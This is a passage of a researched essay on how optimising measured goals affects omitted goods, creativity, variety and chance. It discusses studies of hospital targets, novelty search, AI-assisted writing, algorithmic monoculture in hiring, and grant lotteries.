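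A 2022 analysis by Kesavan and colleagues found that sales in those stores rose by 3.3% and working hours fell by 1.8%, so sales per hour of work rose by 5.1%. Sales probably rose partly because experienced staff, who sell more, were more willing to stay. Employees also reported better sleep. Gap's scheduling before the trial had apparently made hours less predictable and also reduced profit.

The trial had only nine comparison stores, and some of the 19 treatment stores received extra staff at busy times, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. It also shows that Gap's original schedule was not optimal even by the company's own measure. If better software had already found the most profitable schedule, making hours more predictable would have reduced profit. A program would keep hours predictable only as far as this raised sales, as in the hypothetical case of the website and its moderators.

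### Stocks and supply shocks

Slack is spare stock, time or capacity that an organisation seldom uses, so in most years it looks like waste and is easy to remove. Suppose a factory keeps ten days of parts in store, and cutting this to one day would save £100,000 a year. Once in 20 years, on average, a supplier closes for ten days. The factory would then lose nine days of production at £300,000 a day, or £2.7 million. That averages £135,000 a year, so the cut costs £35,000 a year more than it saves. But in most years the supplier stays open, and the manager who made the cut appears to have saved £100,000.

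Researchers have had to wait for real shocks to test this. Raphaël Lafrogne-Joussier, Julien Martin and Isabelle Mejean (2022), in *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains*, studied French firms that had been buying inputs from China just before it locked down in early 2020. Over the next few months, these firms' domestic sales fell by about 5% compared with similar firms. Those that held more stock coped better, but those that had bought the same inputs from several countries did not do noticeably better. Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal (2009) studied about 300 earlier disruptions announced by American companies and found that share prices fell less at companies with more slack in their supply chains. Companies that hold large stocks may also be more cautious in other ways, so neither study isolates the effect of the stock.

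In 1997 a fire destroyed the factory that made nearly all the brake valves for Toyota, the company that made lean production famous. Toyota had only a few hours' supply and had to stop most of its production in Japan. Other suppliers, many of which had never made the part, improvised production within days, so close relationships with suppliers partly substituted for stock. After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota asked suppliers to hold several months of computer chips, which helped it keep building cars in early 2021 when its rivals were running out. It still had to cut production later that year as the stock ran out.

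### What separates the cases

The table sorts the main results. "Held" means that researchers found no clear change, which is weaker than showing that there was none.

| Measured good under pressure | Omitted good | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New eye appointments | Sight of patients awaiting follow-up | Fell |
| Higher school ratings in Texas | Low scorers' later earnings | Fell |
| Savings from smaller stocks | Ability to keep selling during a shortage | Fell |
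| Engagement on Twitter | Users' satisfaction with political posts | Lower than in a chronological feed |
| Accurate prediction of health costs | Extra help for sick Black patients | Lower than with a health objective |
| Marks on Chicago's own test | Younger pupils' marks on the state test | Held |
| Waits for planned treatment | Emergency care and survival of treated patients | Held |
| Time in emergency departments | Survival for 30 days | Rose |
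| Avoiding the lowest rating in Texas | Later earnings | Rose |

Whether an omitted good falls depends partly on whether it complements the measured good or competes with it. Emergency patients survived more often because the target made hospitals treat them sooner. The eye hospital had a limited number of appointments, so each one it gave to a new patient was unavailable to someone who needed a follow-up. Both cases involved English hospitals under the same regime, so the difference does not seem to come from targets as such.

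Resources also matter. English hospitals received more money while they were meeting their targets, which Propper and colleagues think probably made it easier to reorganise services. Their results changed little when they controlled for spending, so money is not the whole explanation. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes a fixed limit on resources, and the hospitals' limit was rising.

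Many of the losses fell on people whom an organisation could leave out of its figures. The Texas schools moved low scorers into special education, and some English hospitals removed patients from their lists. But a neglected group could gain where the organisation needed that group in order to reach its target, as the schools at risk of the lowest rating probably did.

Motives probably explain part of the pattern too. Gruber and colleagues assume that hospitals care about their patients' survival as well as the target, so staff would not leave someone with a knife wound waiting to save a few minutes elsewhere. A program that predicts costs lacks that motive, so the better hospital results may not apply to automated systems.

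No experiment has varied these conditions separately, so they are hypotheses that fit the cases. The result can also depend on when researchers measure it. In Texas, the effects on earnings could be seen only after the pupils had grown up. A study comparing factories with large and small stocks during a calm year would have found that smaller stocks saved money and did no harm.

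## Does optimisation reduce creativity and variety?

That table omits creativity because hospitals, schools and shops rarely record it. People who say that optimisation harms creativity may mean that a person or program pursuing a fixed objective will never find anything new. They may also mean that people who share a tool will produce similar work, even if the tool improves each piece. Either claim could be true without the other. An inventor working alone can get stuck, and a hundred writers using the same assistant can produce books that differ from earlier ones but resemble each other.

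### Deceptive objectives

An objective is deceptive when the route to the goal first leads away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the fingers pull apart and loosens only when they push together. Someone who judged each move by how far apart their fingers were would never escape.

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with simulated robots in mazes. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly tested many robots, kept the highest scorers and copied them with small random changes. In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. Suppose a robot starts 8 metres from the exit, a dead end comes within 2 metres of it, and the real route first leads 12 metres away. A robot in the dead end outscores one that has set off along the real route, so the algorithm keeps the wrong one.

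In the other version, called novelty search, a robot scored higher the further it finished from the places where other robots had ended up. Finishing in a dead end scored lower once several robots had done so. The program stopped when a robot reached the exit, but it gave no points for getting close to it.

| Maze | Runs of each method | Solved by seeking the exit | Solved by seeking novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
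| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hard | 40 | 3 | 39 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 2 | 5 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the exit-seeking version about 56,000. In the hard maze, seeking the exit was no better than choosing robots at random, which succeeded in 4 runs out of 40. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports similar results from later tests. In its most deceptive maze, seeking the exit failed in all 100 runs and novelty search succeeded in 48. A method that rewarded robots for behaving in ways the algorithm had not predicted succeeded in 67.

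Novelty search did badly without the outer walls because a robot could always find somewhere new to stop in the empty space outside. The success of novelty search also depends on what its designers count as different. When Lehman and Stanley treated two robots as alike if they finished equally far from the exit, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Novelty search itself optimises an objective function that people chose, so the experiments are evidence against scoring every step by its apparent closeness to the goal, not against optimisation in general.

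In a maze, straight-line distance to the exit is a proxy for progress. Distance along the corridors would be a much better one, but anyone who could calculate it would already know the way out. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* generalises this, claiming that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of closeness to it helps the search. This is plausible for inventions that depend on parts nobody has imagined yet. Results from mazes cannot show how many real problems are like that, and Lehman and Stanley do not present novelty search as a solution to all of them.

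### Funders that wait

Scientists can face a similar problem when a funder judges them early. Suppose a safe project is certain to produce one useful paper in three years, while a risky one has a 1 in 5 chance of a discovery worth ten such papers. The risky project is worth two papers on average. But a scientist who will lose her grant unless she publishes something will probably choose the safe project, because the risky one would leave her with nothing to publish four times out of five.

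*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared American biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, with those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. The foundation tolerated early failure and let its investigators change direction. The NIH reviewed its scientists more often, expected them to deliver what they had proposed, and was less forgiving at grant renewal.

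The Hughes investigators published highly cited papers at a much higher rate than government-funded scientists with similar records, and they moved further into new subjects. They also published more papers that were rarely cited, as expected of people taking more risks.

The institute picks scientists it expects to do exceptionally well, so Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to resemble the institute's scientists before their appointments. This weighting cannot rule out differences that the institute's judges could see but the researchers could not. The institute also offered generous funding as part of a wider package, so the study does not isolate the effect of patience. Both funders cared about results and differed in when and how strictly they measured them, so the study does not show that scientists do better without any objective.

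### Better stories that resemble each other

The evidence on shared tools comes mostly from studies of generative AI. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 293 people were asked to write very short stories. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one or more ideas. Readers found the assisted stories more creative on average, with the largest gains among less creative writers, but those stories were also more like each other.

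These results are compatible because creativity ratings describe single stories and variety describes a collection. Suppose five writers each have a different plot, and readers rate each story 6 out of 10. An assistant then suggests a plot about a lighthouse to all of them, and readers rate each new story 7. Every writer's rating has risen by a point, but all five stories in their anthology are now about a lighthouse. A writer who gives up the assistant loses the extra point and makes the anthology only a little more varied, so she has little reason to do it. The delivery firms that dropped rest breaks were in a similar position.

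To measure how alike two texts are, researchers usually have a program turn each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doshi and Hauser used this measure to compare the stories in their study.

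*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of many such experiments. In 21 comparisons, people with AI help were more creative by 0.27 standard deviations, which puts the average assisted person above about 61% of those who worked alone. Laypeople gained most, while academics and business people showed no clear gain. But AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations.

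The estimate for diversity is larger but comes from only six experiments in four studies, including Doshi and Hauser's. The size of the fall varied a lot between experiments, but the fall remained clear whichever experiment Holzner and colleagues left out. They caution that the finding may not apply beyond GPT-4 and written work.

### Variety and the best idea

A company looking for one new product needs only the best idea, so it may not mind if the rest are alike. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared human and GPT-4 ideas for products that college students could buy for under $50. Judged by customers' willingness to buy, the AI ideas were better on average and seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. Having an AI rewrite the human ideas made no meaningful difference to their ratings, so smoother writing does not explain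 the gap. The AI ideas were slightly less novel individually and clearly less varied as a set.

A higher average can therefore make up for less variety, but how far it does so depends on how many ideas a company collects. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a normal distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the AI's ideas have an average of 55 and a standard deviation of 8. If the ideas are independent, the best one in each set will on average have this quality:

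| Ideas collected | Best human idea | Best AI idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 65.4 | 67.3 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 80.9 |

The AI does better in a small set because its average is higher, while people do better in a large one because their wider distribution contains more exceptional ideas. The spread in this example is in quality, whereas an embedding measures spread in subject matter. The two are connected, since a thousand versions of a folding umbrella will mostly succeed or fail together, but ideas on a thousand different subjects could still all be dull.

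Terwiesch and colleagues also found that much of the lost variety can be recovered. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. Combining models from different companies helped, as did giving a model random personas or design constraints. When the AI generated 1,000 ideas instead of 100, they covered almost as much of the range as people's ideas did, although they rarely covered some parts of it.

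### Time as a river

Combining models will help less if they give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave every model they tested 100 open-ended requests, based on real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

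A similarity of 0.8 means little without something to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. But two answers to the same request will share a subject and probably a style, even if their ideas are different. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the current version of their paper that the unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

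Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using data from the original study. They compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity score above 0.8, depending on how they sorted the ideas. The original study reported 61% for all pairs of answers to the same request, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Much of the apparent convergence therefore came from answering the same request, but some remains.

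Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model read 750 new answers about time, from 15 models, and label what each one compared time to. About 80% used a river. The rest used varied comparisons, including sculptors, pickpockets, trains and glaciers, rather than forming the single group around weaving that the original paper had suggested. In the part of the original data that Schaeffer and colleagues could examine, 90% of answers used a river.

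Neither study compared these answers with people's. Time as a river is among the oldest human metaphors, so people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. A reliable comparison is harder now that people use language models themselves.

When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

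### AI tools and scientific topics

Scientific research shows a similar split between individual and collective results. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans studied about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, measured by how widely samples of papers spread out in an embedding space.

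One study suggests that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plentiful data. A young scientist can gain by applying a proven method to a large public dataset, even if several rivals are doing the same, while a question with no data attracts few researchers. Because the study covers several decades, much of the AI it examines is older than chatbots.

The comparison is observational, and ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so AI probably does not explain the whole difference in careers. The narrowing is also hard to interpret, since researchers might concentrate on a subject because it is easy or because it is promising. And if AI users write three times as many papers, their work could cover more topics in total even though any sample of it is less varied, much as 1,000 AI product ideas covered a wider range than 100.

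### Discoveries that others can check

Optimisers can also make new discoveries. In the card game Set, players look for three cards that are either all the same or all different on each of four features. Mathematicians study how many cards one can lay out without any such trio, including in versions of the game with more features. For eight features, the largest known collection had 496 cards.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes FunSearch, a system that found a collection of 512 cards with no forbidden trio. A language model wrote short programs that built collections, another program scored the collections by size, and the language model then tried to improve on the best programs. Anyone with the list of cards can use a computer to check that it contains no forbidden trio,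 without trusting Google or knowing how the system found it.

OpenAI claims that the mathematics manuscripts it released in October 2026 contain new results, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. This check can show that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. People still have to confirm that the statement matches what the manuscript says, that nobody had proved it earlier, and that it matters. OpenAI has said the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians outside the company have not had time to referee the collection, so for now the claim that the results are new depends mostly on OpenAI's word.

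FunSearch is good evidence against the view that a fixed objective always blocks discovery. Its score was an exact measure of the final result's quality, because a larger valid collection of cards is a better answer. Its designers also guarded against dead ends by letting several groups of programs evolve separately, so that one early success could not take over. Novelists have no comparable program to score their work. These discoveries also do not show that shared tools preserve variety, since one model could prove hundreds of new theorems in much the same way.

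### Rewarding variety

Designers can also write variety into the objective. Some evolutionary algorithms sort designs into boxes by their features and keep the best design in each box. A furniture company might sort chairs by weight and number of legs, so that a heavy chair with three legs is compared only with others of that kind. The algorithm then produces a range of good chairs rather than many versions of the best one.

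This protects only the kinds of variety that somebody chose to measure. If the boxes ignore how a chair looks, every chair in the catalogue could have the same style. Goodhart's law also applies to measures of variety. A chatbot could lower the measured similarity between its answers by changing its vocabulary while repeating its ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues could not rule out that this explained part of the effect of their reworded requests.

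### When less variety is a loss

Some variety is worth losing, such as the differences between underwriters' quotes described in *Noise*. The studies of stories, product ideas and scientific papers show that AI can make work more alike, but most do not test whether this leaves anyone worse off.

Ratings of individual stories can favour a uniform anthology over a varied one that gives every reader more stories they love. Suppose one anthology has ten lighthouse stories, and every reader gives each of them a 7. A second has five funny stories and five sad ones. Half the readers give the funny stories 9 and the sad ones 3, and the other half do the reverse. The second anthology's average rating is only 6, but every reader rates five of its stories 9 and none of the lighthouse stories above 7.

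Researchers could test for this kind of loss by randomly assigning whole writing classes to work with or without a shared assistant, since the effect appears only across a group. They could then let readers browse each class's collection and choose what to finish, instead of asking them to rate one story at a time. If readers found favourites as often in the assisted collections as in the others, the similarity would have harmed them little. A year later, researchers could take the assistant away and ask for new stories to see whether the writers themselves had become more alike. In science and product design, the test would have to run until the best ideas from each group had succeeded or failed, which might take decades.

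## Is chance a defect or a good?

When two underwriters quote different premiums for the same customer, the price depends on who happens to handle the file. *Noise* treats this kind of chance as a defect. People who defend chance usually mean other kinds. A school may draw lots for its last place, and an employer may hire an unusual applicant partly to learn whether people like her do well. Someone looking for a library book may notice a better one beside it.

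Chance can mean inconsistent judgement, a deliberate lottery, exploration or an unplanned encounter. A person can oppose one of these and defend another without contradiction. Cass Sunstein, for example, co-wrote *Noise*, which criticises inconsistent judgement, and argued in *Republic.com* (2001) that a democracy needs its citizens to come across material they would not have chosen in advance.

### Equal claims and close claims

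In *Fairness* (1990), John Broome argues that a lottery can be the fairest way to allocate a good that several people have a claim to but cannot share. By a claim he means a reason, such as need or merit, why fairness requires that someone get the good. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and have equal claims to it. If a hospital simply picks one, it overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives each patient a chance of getting the kidney, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the loser's claim.

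Fairness in this sense concerns only how people fare relative to each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that if no candidate gets any of the good, "fairness has been perfectly achieved". The reason not to throw a kidney away is that it will save somebody, which is a separate consideration from fairness.

Lotteries for school places caused a public outcry in the English city of Brighton and Hove, a case Saunders discusses in *The Equality of Lotteries*. He prefers a lottery to an auction because it excludes unjust influences, and thinks an artificial lottery can be better than a "natural" one. Inconsistent judgement is at best a natural lottery, since nobody has arranged for the chances to be equal. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, reject inconsistent judgement as a substitute for a deliberate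 draw, because people's biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups.

A common objection is that claims are rarely equal, and a simple draw ignores small differences in merit. In response, Broome proposes weighting the lottery so that a slightly stronger claim gets a slightly better chance. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two patients whose chances of surviving with the kidney are 51% and 49%. Adapting an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker, they then change those chances to 99% and 1%. If the second patient won that draw, the result would seem very unfair to the first.

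Both weighted lotteries lose the same number of lives on average compared with always choosing the stronger patient. If the patient who doesn't get the kidney dies, always choosing the stronger patient in the close case saves 51 people per 100 kidneys, while the lottery saves 0.51 × 51 + 0.49 × 49, or about 50. In Hooker's case the figures are 99 and about 98. The second lottery seems worse, despite the equal average loss, because on the rare occasions when the weaker patient wins, someone the kidney would almost certainly have saved dies so that someone with almost no chance of surviving can have it. Jain and colleagues conclude that a lottery should cover only the closer claims.

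Some philosophers doubt that fairness requires a lottery between unequal claims. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, suggest that a job might go to the person with the strongest claim. They add that even if Broome is right, some randomness is not always better than none. If the fair chances for two applicants were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger applicant would be closer to fair than tossing a coin.

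### Arbitrary rules at scale

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is being silly but usually wrongs no one. They call a rule arbitrary if it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. An applicant who complained about such a rule would be claiming that the employer had a duty to her to pursue his own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see why he would. He could still wrong her by breaking a promise to use certain criteria, or by rejecting her for her race, even if that served his aims.

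An arbitrary hiring rule becomes a more serious problem when many employers apply it. Creel and Hellman imagine a training set in which the few graduates of Williams College all happened to be rated as terrible employees. A program trained on it could reject every Williams graduate, and if most employers bought that program, the graduates would lose access to a large part of the job market. An exclusion that serious needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Breaking up a monopoly might not be enough to prevent it, because rival programs trained on the same data could make the same mistake.

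Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 1 in 3,125. If they all use the same algorithm, and so make the same error, the chance is 1 in 5.

| | Independent errors | One shared algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average wrongful rejections per applicant | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected by nobody | 33% | 80% |
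| Rejected by all five | 0.03% | 20% |

An auditor who checked one employer at a time would find the same 20% error rate in both columns. The shared algorithm spares most qualified applicants any rejection and concentrates the errors on the rest.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that such examples implicitly change the number of jobs. If five firms have one vacancy each and fill them all, five people get jobs whether the firms share a ranking or not. The runner-up at one firm may be the first choice at the next. Using different algorithms can also shut out a strong candidate, because every firm may rank that person second to a different favourite.

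They also doubt that a shared algorithm is more likely to leave the same people jobless year after year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both reverse their rankings the next year, they still hire A and C, and B is jobless again.

This reply works best for jobs, since a person normally holds only one at a time but can have several interviews. If five employers each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants and share a ranking, 75 applicants get no interview. If each employer draws its 25 by lot, only about 24 get none. Hedden and Raghavan think an interview that doesn't lead to a job is often worth little, so they would want to know whether interviewing more people changes who gets hired.

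### A better algorithm and worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) had earlier proved, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, that sharing an algorithm can harm employers too. They model two firms that each hire one person. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms, and accepts any offer. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can get its list from its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or from a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same list.

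The result holds under two conditions. When two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the first name on a list must be better, on average, than the second name on it. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate list. Then, however accurate the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people if neither did.

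One of their versions assumes that a list becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose that factor is 0.5 for evaluators and 0.45 for the algorithm, and that one of three candidates is outstanding while the others are about equally ordinary. An evaluator puts the outstanding candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 61%. These are a firm's chances of hiring her:

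| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses its evaluator | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

The algorithm is better for a firm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate falls from 44.2% to 43.9%. When the algorithm wrongly ranks her last, both firms miss her. With separate evaluators, the second firm might have noticed her.

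The loss in this example is tiny and would disappear if the algorithm were slightly more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example in which the loss is about 4%. Their conditions do not hold for some kinds of error, and under one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the total loss in a related market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve greatly if firms respond strategically to a shared ranking instead of following it.

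Hedden and Raghavan add that human evaluators don't make independent errors either, since many overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. Their simulations also included a third arrangement, in which all the firms used the average of their separate estimates. This produced the best hires, slightly ahead of firms acting on their own estimates and further ahead of firms that shared a single estimate. The advantage of having several evaluators therefore comes from their extra information. Averaging keeps that information and removes much of the noise, though rival firms may not want to pay for each other's research.

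### Shared models in real hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that used the same screening company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not. Employers usually rejected people without a recommendation. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so their applications to other employers in that period used the same results.

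Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each decision had been independent at that rate, about 3% of these people would have been rejected from all four. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. However many applications people made, more of them were rejected from every position than a more careful estimate of chance predicted.

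A good screening tool would produce some of this excess, since a person unsuited to one job is often unsuited to similar ones. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance at work. For comparison, they used an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American employers. The pattern of rejections was close to what would be expected if the employers had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so the employers had few differences in merit to agree about.

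Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 models. Each applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations, but people apply to only a few jobs. An applicant choosing from a plausible range of positions would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Buying models from different suppliers may not do much to prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using public test results and a CV-screening task. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

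### Drawing lots near the line

Jain and colleagues argue for adding chance to decisions about who gets a scarce good when predictions are uncertain. One reason is that people with weaker claims should still have some chance of receiving it. Another is that a program cannot reliably tell people apart near its cut-off, so a fixed ranking treats uncertain differences between them as certain. If many organisations use similar rankings, the same people are rejected each time.

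Researchers tested a partial lottery on Swiss records of unemployed people. Models predicted who would stay out of work for at least a year, and an imaginary programme had places for a quarter of the unemployed people. When the places went to those with the highest predictions, about 63% of the people chosen did stay out of work that long. In the partial lottery, half the places went to those with the highest predictions, and the rest went by weighted draw to people on either side of the cut-off. This reduced the programme's success at finding the long-term unemployed by only 0.8%.

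In a separate simulation with three or more decision-makers, the share of people rejected by everyone fell by more than a fifth, at a loss of about 2% in expected benefit. Creel and Hellman suggest another method: keep several equally accurate models and pick one at random for each decision. At least one model's assessment then supports the choice of each successful applicant.

Jain and colleagues would not draw lots in criminal trials. A court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and there is no limit on how many it can acquit.

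### Lotteries for research grants

Research funders have tried partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove weak proposals, sometimes fund the outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and the British Academy introduced one for small grants in 2022.

Ordinary grant review already involves a lot of luck. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) used the scores of an Australian funding panel to estimate how its decisions would vary with different reviewers. About 9% of proposals would always have received funding and 61% never would. Whether the other 29% were funded depended on who reviewed them. An open draw among these proposals would at least give them equal chances.

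Lotteries have saved applicants less work than their supporters hoped. Herbert and colleagues (2013) estimated that Australian researchers spent 550 working years on proposals for a single funding round. But when Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants for the New Zealand grants, most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their proposals. A funder that wants to save applicants time probably has to shorten the application form as well.

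Of the 126 applicants who answered the survey, 63% supported the lottery for the Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% against. Winners were more supportive than losers. The British Academy has reported more applications from researchers from minority ethnic backgrounds since its lottery began, but it had no comparison group, so other changes could explain the increase.

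Researchers still know little about whether lotteries lead to better or worse research. Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that those with better review scores produced more publications and citations, which is a reason not to draw lots among all proposals. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the best-scoring of these grants and found that their scores predicted productivity poorly. Together these results support a draw among good proposals whose scores are close. A draw also makes the question easier to study, because only luck separates the winners from the losers. Funders could follow both groups for ten years and compare their work.

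### Trying what looks worse

An employer has hired 400 people from one university, of whom 60% did well, and four from another, of whom two did well. If she always chooses the university with the better record, she will never hire from the second one again, even if 80% of its graduates would have done well.

Computer scientists call this a conflict between exploiting what one knows and exploring what one does not. One standard method adds to each option's average a bonus that shrinks as evidence about that option accumulates. The second university, with only four past hires, would get a large bonus, so the employer would try it again. The method need not involve randomness, but it does require someone to accept a choice that looks worse today so that others can choose better later.

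Hedden and Raghavan think a lack of exploration may be the most compelling objection to shared algorithms. In their simulations, people took turns choosing between two options of unknown quality, always taking the one with the better record. When everyone shared one record, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option. Groups with separate records were more likely to discover which option was better, because some groups had better luck at the start.

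A short trial can easily miss the benefit of exploration. Su and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, note that ordinary tests on recommendation platforms often find that exploration has no effect on engagement, or a negative one. They ran experiments on a large video service and tracked the supply of videos over time. Showing people unproven videos increased the number the service could usefully recommend, which later improved users' experience.

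### Serendipity in recommendations

A serendipitous recommendation is both unexpected and welcome. Random recommendations are usually irrelevant, so designers have to look for things a person would like but would probably not have found otherwise.

Personalisation alone can narrow what each person sees. In an experiment on Spotify, Holtz and colleagues (2020) gave some users podcast recommendations based on their music, and others a list of podcasts popular among similar people. Personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by 29%. They made each person's listening about 12% less diverse but made the whole group's listening about 6% more diverse.

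Minmin Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tried several ways of encouraging exploration on a platform with billions of users. They linked serendipity to better long-term experience, which they judged by how many casual users became regular ones. This is encouraging, but coming back often is itself a form of engagement, and a platform can increase it without improving anyone's life.

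A surprise chosen by a program also differs from Sunstein's unplanned encounters, which may be unwelcome at first. A newspaper reader who comes across a report about a distant famine might rate it poorly as a recommendation but be glad years later to have read it. None of these trials measured whether people came to value an item long after they saw it.

Chance encounters can matter outside media too. Boudreau and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions for sharing ideas, so chance determined who met. Pairs who attended the same session were 75% more likely than other pairs to apply for a grant together, though few pairs in either group did.

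### Which kinds survive the case against noise

Inconsistent judgement is the hardest kind of chance to defend for its own sake. It can spread errors around and bring in independent information, but a weighted lottery spreads errors more fairly, and averaging several opinions uses the information better. An insurer could ask three underwriters for independent quotes and charge the average. The danger is that an organisation will remove the inconsistency by buying the same program as everyone else, without adding a lottery or a second opinion.

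Deliberate lotteries are compatible with the case against noise when claims are about equally strong and the good cannot be divided, because there is no single right winner. Exploration is also defensible if people record the results and act on them, and if the same people do not always bear the burden of the experiments. The case for unplanned encounters depends more on judgement, since their benefits may take years to appear and nobody knows in advance what to measure.

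## Does human imperfection have value?

An insurer that averages three underwriters' quotes removes much of their inconsistency, which has no value. People who defend human imperfection usually mean something else by it, perhaps that people make mistakes, that they have limits and need one another, or that officials apply rules with discretion.

A human imperfection could be good in itself, useful for something else, or merely familiar. It helps to imagine having an imperfection's benefits without the imperfection to tell whether it is only useful. If a pupil could learn algebra just as well without ever getting an equation wrong, and would lose nothing by it, then her wrong answers were only useful. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for familiarity in 2006. Someone who thinks it would be bad if people remembered more should ask whether it would be good if they remembered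 less. If they want neither change, they need a reason to think that human memory is already about right.

### Effort and mistakes

The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in the 1990s for conditions that slow learners down or cause more mistakes during practice, but help them remember more later. Examples include spreading practice over several days and trying to recall an answer before looking it up.

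In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke asked students to read a short passage and then either read it again or write down what they could remember. Five minutes later, those who had reread it recalled 81% and the others 75%. After a week, those who had reread it recalled 42% and the others 56%. A program that chose study methods by their results after five minutes would choose rereading, even though it left students remembering less a week later.

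A difficulty is desirable only if it makes learners do useful mental work and they can overcome it. A noisy classroom also slows pupils down, but it does not help them learn.

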